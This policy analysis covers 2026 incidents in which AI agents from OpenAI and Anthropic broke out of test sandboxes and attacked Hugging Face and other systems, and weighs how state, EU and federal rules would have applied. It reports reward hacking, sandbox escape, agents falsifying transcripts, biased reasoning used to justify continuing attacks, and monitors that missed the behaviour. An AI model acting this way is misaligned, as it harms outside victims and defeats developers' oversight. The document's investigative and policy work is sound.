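Anthropic, by contrast, had the records but generally reviewed only a sample of them, after the tests had finished. It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but not the ones in which its models reached the internet. Anthropic has since run its new monitors on the incident records. Those that can block an action as it happens reliably caught the behaviour. Others, which review a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated led them to the same conclusion.

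A company that promised only to monitor its agents could keep that promise even if the monitor missed the company's most worrying incident. Anthropic disclosed this weakness voluntarily, and outsiders would probably not have found it otherwise.

### Notification after discovery

Both developers did better at notification. None of the 2023 White House commitments specifically required a company to tell the victim of a break-in by its models, and no general federal rule set a deadline, although other legal deadlines may have applied. OpenAI still told Hugging Face within hours. Anthropic's case is stronger evidence of good practice, because the two organisations it reached had not noticed anything and might never have found out otherwise.

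OpenAI's speed on 20 July helped Hugging Face less, because Hugging Face had already contained the attack. Before then, its staff had to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events without knowing who was responsible. They first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but the models' safeguards blocked requests containing attack code, so they used GLM-5.2, an open model, instead. OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack with most such safeguards turned off.

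OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about its own data on 17 July. If it had recognised then that it might be the source of the July attack, it could have saved Hugging Face three days of uncertainty. It could also have warned Hugging Face in May, when agents in an unrelated training run used other people's exposed credentials to create a private data store on the site. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack, but agents had already used Hugging Face accounts without permission more than six weeks earlier.

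In a 28 July update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few accounts in other tests. It was still notifying the owners of those services.

Each disclosure also led to others. Hugging Face's statement gave OpenAI something to compare with its own evidence, and Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement. This supports Amodei's argument that one company's good practice puts pressure on the rest. But the pressure has limits. Although Anthropic encouraged other developers on 30 July to review their own tests, the Gemini case was not publicly confirmed until seven weeks later, and then only because of the press.

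### The developers' own explanations

OpenAI's explanation begins with impossible tasks in ExploitGym, the set of cyber exercises it was using. The set had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The company had trained the research model to be highly persistent, so instead of giving up on an impossible task, the model looked for other ways to get a passing score, which AI researchers call reward hacking.

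Training had also encouraged the behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it, but found a way to copy the original and received a reward. When OpenAI later reviewed training runs that had contributed to the model, it found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had become more common as training went on.

OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of circumstances. Its scale was unusual, but its causes were less so. Agents had been trying to get around the sandbox since May, and impossible tasks are common enough that Anthropic now tells its testers to look for them. OpenAI also says its models are far less likely to attack outside systems when it runs them with the instructions and software it uses in its products. In one of its tests, the tendency fell more than a hundredfold. This is reassuring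 for customers, but the incident happened in a test without those protections.

Anthropic changed its explanation. On 30 July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told they had no internet access and believed the real systems were part of the exercise. It was also somewhat reassured that the research model had stopped when it realised its target was real.

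By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. When researchers reran the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes two faults: recklessness, and biased reasoning in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it carried on in most reruns.

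In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, still did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well these figures predict behaviour outside a simulation.

Anthropic did not find a single root cause. It suspects that flawed training exercises, which models could pass only by cheating or could easily cheat on, were partly responsible. To test this, it trained a model on 80 such exercises, and in simulations that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The result shows that flawed exercises can produce the behaviour, but not that they did so in Mythos 5. Biased reasoning did not become more frequent during Anthropic's normal training, which is evidence against a simple version of the theory.

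Anthropic deserves credit for the revision, which also shows why a company's first report should not be treated as final. In July, readers could easily have concluded that fixing the internet connection would solve most of the problem. Without the later study, nobody outside the company could have known that Mythos 5 would probably have attacked even with better evidence.

### What outside investigators could check

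OpenAI invited METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to study its agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own report. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack.

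METR also corrected OpenAI's account of the motive. OpenAI had said in July that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal test answers. METR concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked. The agents already knew how to produce the answers, but feared that the scorer would check how they had got them and disqualify them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on that check.

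The two reports also differ on whether agents managed to falsify their records. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see. METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Both findings could be right if they concern different records. The question is important because investigators of any future incident will depend on such transcripts.

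The investigation had limits, most of which METR describes itself:

- **Scope.** OpenAI set the period, 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a start date of 7 July, which is when most of the transcripts METR reviewed begin. The earlier training incidents, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the company's handling of the incident were all excluded.
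- **Evidence.** OpenAI supplied the data, including about 1,300 transcripts. There was so much that METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents it calls "often-unreliable".
- **Publication.** OpenAI could remove any non-public information apart from the general terms of the investigation. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it.
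- **Independence.** METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It also says that some of its decisions about drafting and redaction took into account the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future.

The most serious of these is the scope. METR could explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but not why staff let the test continue on 27 June or resumed testing on 7 July. Those decisions matter most for judging whether a developer can be trusted to police itself, and the public has only OpenAI's account of them. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped check OpenAI's key findings, but it was working for OpenAI and its lawyers.

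METR called the exercise an excellent precedent and praised OpenAI for sharing more data when asked. The researchers had expected to stay for two days, and OpenAI invited them back twice. A commenter on the version posted on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, thought the terms were far too restrictive. The commenter wanted neutral investigators to control what they publish and to have the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and suggested that a law might have to require this.

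METR has since said that researchers conducting a thorough investigation should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closer to this. It gives METR access to records from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks at first, and the two sides can extend it. Anthropic discovered the January incident while preparing those records for METR, before the investigation began. But Anthropic could have refused such terms, and any developer still can.

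### Pauses, a shelved release and embedded evaluators

Both developers stopped some of their work. OpenAI halted the ExploitGym tests on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July, though it found and shut down another version from the same family four days later. Forlini (2026) reported a wider pause on 18 August in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. That month OpenAI also said a significant part of its work on Astra, its next major model, would stay paused until it met stricter security requirements.

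Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of a problem. It later paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. By 31 August it had restarted its cyber tests and most of the training, but some high-risk exercises still needed human review.

These pauses were real concessions from companies in a close race, and they are the best evidence that developers will restrain themselves, but they came after the damage. On 7 July, OpenAI reopened its cyber tests even though its agents had just taken over one of its own services. Two weeks later, when there was a publicly known victim and national attention, it stopped much more of its work. The companies also decided for themselves what to pause and when to resume, and outsiders could not confirm that the work had stopped.

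OpenAI had a further incident during a training run on 20 September, 25 days after it published its plan to prevent another escape. The company paused training again and shelved a planned release. Withholding a model from customers would not have protected Hugging Face, because the model that did most of the damage was never meant for release.

In September Anthropic pledged to admit the embedded evaluators that Amodei had proposed, and OpenAI made a similar pledge. This could address the largest gap in METR's July investigation, which was that it began only after the attack. An evaluator inside OpenAI on 27 June might have read the agents' messages and asked why the test was still running. An evaluator who could also report incidents outside the company might have revealed the Gemini or Medicare cases sooner.

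An embedded evaluator would help less with containment, and could not have known about the hidden flaws in OpenAI's sandbox. The evaluator would also need to see tests run by partners such as Irregular, where all four of Anthropic's incidents began. Amodei's proposal would let evaluators check and report but not stop a test, so a test could continue if the staff on duty disagreed with them, as OpenAI's responders might have in June.

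## What binding rules would have required in the same incidents

California and the European Union already have binding rules for frontier developers, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The reporting duties in these rules would have changed little in the 2026 incidents. Most of the incident types that the three states require developers to report involve death, injury or catastrophic damage, and none of the rules requires a developer to tell the victim. The laws could have done more by holding developers to their own safety frameworks and, in Illinois, by giving an auditor access to their internal controls.

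### The rules in three states and Europe

California passed the first of these laws, *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53), in 2025. New York followed with the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and Illinois with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

All three apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which a threshold based only on pre-training would miss. All of these developers must report incidents, but the states can fine only those with annual revenue above $500 million for failing to do so.

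The EU AI Act sets duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act applies to developers whether or not they sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

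| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits a year later | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Reportable incident | "Critical safety incident" | Same definition | Same definition | "Serious incident", which the code treats as including serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that one occurred | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe that one occurred | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
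| Who is told | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and attorney general | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Outside checks | No required audit | No required audit | Yearly independent audit | Outside model evaluations under the code, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

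If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours and require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, while the European maximum is $1.5 billion.

### What counts as an incident

The three states define a critical safety incident as any of the following:

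1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

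A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A thief could therefore copy a frontier model's weights without triggering a report if nobody was hurt and the theft did not lead to a catastrophe.

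New York's law originally had a broader definition, which covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, including a model acting autonomously without a user's request, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. National Law Review also lists critical failures of technical or administrative controls and unauthorised use of a model. On 27 March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the narrower version, which aligned some key definitions with California's, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. The amendment also postponed the law's start to January 2027. The original version was due to take effect 90 days after it became law in December 2025, well before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The original version also had maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency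 bill*.

### The attack on Hugging Face

SB 53 was in force in July, but the attack only arguably meets its definition of a critical safety incident. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and no published account describes damage near $1 billion. The only category that might apply is the fourth, which covers a model deceiving its developer.

The attack arguably qualified. The agents got around OpenAI's sandbox, and METR found falsified passages in some of their transcripts. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, not trying to provoke them into deceiving it. Hundreds of agents attacking a company without human direction could also be evidence of a greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI could answer that exploiting a software flaw is not deception, that the agents had not altered the logs its monitors see, and that a search for test answers does not show a risk of mass death. A cautious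 developer would have filed a report, but a court might well not fine a developer that failed to file.

If the attack did qualify, OpenAI had until 4 August to report it, 15 days after discovering it on 20 July. It announced its role on 21 July. Counting the 15 days from the 27 June alert instead would not have helped Hugging Face much, because the deadline would have been 12 July, a day after the break-in began.

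Under a 72-hour reporting deadline, officials might have received a warning in time. Staff found on 5 July that agents had taken control of an internal service, so the deadline would have fallen on 8 July, three days before the attack. But the agents had not yet broken into Hugging Face, so a report would have been required only if the law covered containment failures. New York's original definition might have covered them. The state's officials could then have asked OpenAI why it had resumed testing on 7 July, though a reporting duty alone would not have let them stop the tests.

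European law has a different gap, because the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a developer puts a model on the market. OpenAI attributed most of the attack to a research model it used only internally. But a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer safeguards also took part, and GPT-5.6 Sol had been on general release since 9 July. If that brought the attack within the Act, the code's deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach was five days, or 25 July, though the Commission could not yet impose fines.

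### Anthropic's incidents and the later cases

Anthropic's incidents fit the states' definition less well. A setup error had left the internet connection open, so the models did not need to deceive the company to get online. Several models also appeared to treat real systems as part of an exercise. The table gives the deadlines that would have applied if each event had met the relevant definition and every rule had been in force.

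| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's three incidents | Anthropic's fourth incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer knew | 20 July | 24 July | August |
| New York and Illinois deadline | 23 July | 27 July | 4 August to 3 September |
| European code, cybersecurity breach | 25 July | 29 July | 6 August to 5 September |
| California deadline | 4 August | 8 August | 16 August to 15 September |
| Developer's public disclosure | 21 July | 30 July | 9 September |
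| Meets the states' definition? | Arguably | Probably not | Probably not |
| Would the rule require telling the victim? | No | No | No |

With a broader definition, the 72-hour deadline would have required Anthropic to tell officials about the first three incidents three days before it told the public, and about the fourth at least six days before. Neither deadline would have shortened the months it took Anthropic to learn what its models had done.

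A duty to notify victims might have helped more with the Medicare and Gemini incidents, which took nearly three months or longer to come to light. How much time a deadline would have saved depends on when the developers found out. In the April case, outsiders reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview through a supplier. The states' definition would not cover that case unless it involved some catastrophic harm, but New York's original definition listed unauthorised use.

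Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI or Anthropic filed a report under SB 53, because the law exempts incident reports from California's public records act. From 1 January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized yearly summary of the reports. New York's first summary is due a year later and Illinois's a year after that.

### When a developer's framework becomes binding

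SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer can face a penalty for breaking its framework even if nobody was harmed and no customer was misled, so the attorney general avoids two problems the Federal Trade Commission has with broken promises. The framework must cover ten subjects, including security for unreleased weights, responses to critical safety incidents, and catastrophic risks from internal use, such as a model that circumvents oversight.

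For the Hugging Face attack, this may be a stronger basis for enforcement than the reporting duty. If OpenAI's framework had said that staff would stop any test in which agents escaped their limits, the decision to continue on 27 June would have been a violation, whether or not the later attack counted as a critical safety incident. If the framework had said only that staff would investigate, they would have complied.

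Under SB 53, a developer can still weaken its framework without officials' approval, but it has to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore makes it harder to break a promise secretly than to withdraw it openly. In February, Anthropic openly withdrew its pledge to pause and gave a long explanation.

California also receives information that federal officials lack. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. In New York, developers can use a different schedule only if the state office agrees. The federal pre-release review has no equivalent for models that a company never plans to release.

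SB 53 also protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the state, federal authorities or their managers. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and generally share its reports with directors every quarter. These rules could have helped the OpenAI employees who reportedly raised concerns about the company's models' cybersecurity months before July, if the law covered their jobs and complaints.

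### Who would check the developers

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must see unredacted versions of published documents and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

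The Illinois law has rules on independence, publication and a penalty, which the White House Accord lacks. It does less to set a common standard. It refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", but auditors have no settled method for testing whether an AI agent can escape.

The audit also depends heavily on the developer's own framework. An auditor could probably have found Anthropic's open internet connection if the framework had promised isolated test environments and the auditor had inspected one. The law does not require that promise, but it does require a detailed assessment of internal controls, which gives a thorough auditor some room to look further.

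California has passed rules for AI auditors but does not require developers to hire them. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final law does not. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes as an effort to stop companies from being the sole judges of their own technology. Under AB 1405, anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law must register from 1 January 2029. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company within the past 12 months.

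SB 813, which takes effect on 1 January, creates a voluntary tier of state-approved auditors called Independent Verification Organizations, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. An audit may help a developer reduce its legal liability. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that on 18 September Newsom ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward by about a year. His order also raises the possibility of placing these organisations inside frontier developers and creating a government-verified "kill switch". If California placed the auditors inside developers, the companies' pledge to admit embedded evaluators could become a legal duty.

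### Federal reporting by the victims of cyberattacks

The 2022 Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act places the reporting duty on the victim of an attack. It will require covered companies to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. The duty begins only after CISA finishes a rule defining which companies and incidents count.

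CISA proposed that rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 deadline for finishing it. In June 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) noted that "reportable incident" still had no settled definition. The duty could therefore hardly have applied to the July attack.

Even a finished rule would have put the main duty on Hugging Face, if the company was covered. Hugging Face had already informed law enforcement by 16 July, but it did not know who the attacker was, and only OpenAI could supply that information. A federal rule for AI incidents would need to apply to the developer whose agent broke in, because the victim may never discover the intrusion. Two of the organisations that Anthropic contacted had not noticed the intrusions into their systems.

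### How voluntary pipeline guidance became binding

The executive branch can turn voluntary guidance into binding rules quickly if Congress has given it the power. On 7 May 2021, a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down the largest fuel pipeline on the East Coast for several days. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which was responsible for pipeline security, had relied on voluntary guidelines.

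On 27 May, 20 days after the attack, TSA announced a security directive for operators of critical pipelines. They had to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours, appoint a cybersecurity coordinator available at all times, and compare their practices with the voluntary guidelines within 30 days. A second directive in July required specific protections against ransomware, a recovery plan and a review of each company's network design.

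TSA could act under 49 U.S.C. § 114(l)(2), a statute passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It lets the agency issue a directive without notice or public comment if it must act immediately to protect transport security. Such a directive lapses after 90 days unless a government oversight board ratifies it.

Moving quickly led to complaints from pipeline operators, who said TSA had consulted them too little and had written detailed rules better suited to office computers than to the equipment that controls pumps and valves. A software update that takes a few minutes on an office computer may require a shutdown on a control system. In 2022 TSA extended the reporting deadline to 24 hours and replaced many of the detailed instructions with security outcomes that companies could achieve in their own way. It did not propose a permanent rule until November 2024.

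No federal AI statute gives any agency a similar power. If one had in July, officials could have ordered every developer to disconnect its hacking tests from the internet within days of OpenAI's announcement. Such an order would have required Anthropic to check its connections immediately, though it began doing so within two days anyway. Slower developers would have had less choice about when to check.

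The state laws don't fill this gap. New York's law lets the new state office consider additional reporting and publication requirements, including information after an incident, but not order a developer to change its safeguards. The EU comes closer. After an evaluation raises serious concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require a developer to reduce the risk, and it can restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. But that power is hard to use against a research model that never reaches the market.

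### The order against state AI laws

Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed in December 2025, is meant to discourage states from regulating AI. It relies on Justice Department lawsuits and the threat of less federal broadband money, according to IAPP. The order can't override a state law by itself, because that requires legislation from Congress or action by an agency under a power Congress gave it.

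New York enacted its law days after Trump signed the order. Illinois followed on 6 July, despite what Levi and colleagues call strong opposition from the administration. A court could still strike down part of a state law for conflicting with a federal statute or burdening interstate commerce too heavily, but the states have written their laws so that the rest can remain in force.

California and New York also allow for a federal reporting system. California's Office of Emergency Services can recognise a federal law, regulation or even guidance document if its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard instead, but breaking it violates California law. New York has a similar provision and requires copies of the reports.

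Developers could therefore face penalties for not complying with the Super Intelligence Force's planned warning system, even without a new federal statute. Officials would first have to publish a suitable standard, a state would have to recognise it, and the developer would have to choose it. Illinois would be harder to satisfy because it also requires the federal alternative to include equivalent independent audits.

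### What only Congress can supply

Congress could impose the same duties on every American developer and give federal officials clear authority to stop dangerous tests. It could also give CAISI a permanent legal basis. States can regulate incidents and audits, but they lack the classified intelligence and weapons expertise that federal testers can use.

The main federal proposals would have done different things in July:

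- **The FRONTIER Act** comes closest to the failures at OpenAI and Anthropic because it deals with internal risk management, provided that its duties extend to internal tests.
- **The American AI Security Act** deals with models before release, but OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage.
- **The AI Kill Switch Act** would let officials order a shutdown, but they would first need to know that something had gone wrong, and an internal research model may not count as one of the "products" it covers.
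- **The Great American AI Act** is a bipartisan discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June.

In June OpenAI called for a mandatory CAISI evaluation before release, yearly independent audits, and federal rules that would replace state laws on the same risks. Khan points out that under this plan CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Days later, Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests.

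Khan mainly objects to the timing of OpenAI's plan. Congress can cancel state laws on the day a federal statute takes effect, but CAISI may need years to develop tests for loss of control and to certify auditors. In the meantime, developers might face no working state or federal rules. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement is ready.

### The new Congress and the president's veto

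The November elections made federal rules more likely, but Trump can still veto them. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants AI development to slow down, says Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate.

| Step | Votes needed | Republican votes needed if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |
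| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 40 |

These figures assume that every member votes. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 Senate votes, partly because Republicans such as Josh Hawley and John Kennedy have pushed for action. He doubts that Congress would override a veto of strong rules, and warns that supporters might have to weaken a bill until it achieved little.

Narrower measures have a better chance of passing. Wiblin sees signs of large majorities for whistleblower protection and for mandatory incident reporting to Congress. Supporters could also attach provisions to the yearly defence bill or to government funding bills, which are harder for a president to veto. Wiblin suggests funding the federal testing centre this way. Congressional committees can demand testimony under oath without Trump's signature, and could ask OpenAI why staff let the test continue on 27 June,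 a decision that METR's investigation did not cover.

A reporting duty attached to a defence bill would probably be the easiest of these measures to defend to Trump, because it would not delay releases or require a licence. His task force is already considering whether the law should require developers to report breaches.

### Paperwork, over-reporting and slow amendment

Developers already face what Levi and colleagues call an "emerging patchwork" of state laws. From January they may have to report the same incident to three states, with different deadlines and forms. New York and Illinois will also charge large developers for administering the laws. The burden is moderate for now, because the definitions largely match and developers can include the required information in the technical reports they already publish with new models.

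Audits are more expensive, and Khan compares them to a "tollbooth" for a start-up entering the frontier. But Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold postpones that cost until a developer is large. Khan also counts only roughly five frontier developers, whereas CISA estimated that its proposed cyber rule would apply to more than 300,000 organisations.

Over-reporting is a more serious danger if lawmakers remove the requirement of death or catastrophic risk without replacing it. If developers had to report every time a model did something unrequested, an agency could receive more reports than it could handle, including accounts of agents that edited the wrong file. Requiring reports only when an agent entered an outside system without permission would produce far fewer. Anthropic found only four serious cases in searches of its own records. Even if OpenAI and the other developers had several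 times as many, a small office could read all the reports.

Such a rule would still not have covered the warnings of 27 June and 5 July, when OpenAI knew only that agents had misused its own systems. Lawmakers could add a second category for agents that defeat a barrier meant to contain them, and let developers cover repeated attempts from the same test in one report.

Statutory definitions that turn out to be wrong are slow to correct. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but it is not required to do so for the definition of a critical safety incident. New York's office can add reporting requirements by rule, which should be faster than amending the statute. Federal rulemaking requires public comments and written reasons, which make it harder for companies to influence officials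 privately, but it can take years. To allow faster action, Congress could let an agency issue an emergency directive that expires after 90 days unless an independent board approves it, while requiring an ordinary rule for anything permanent.
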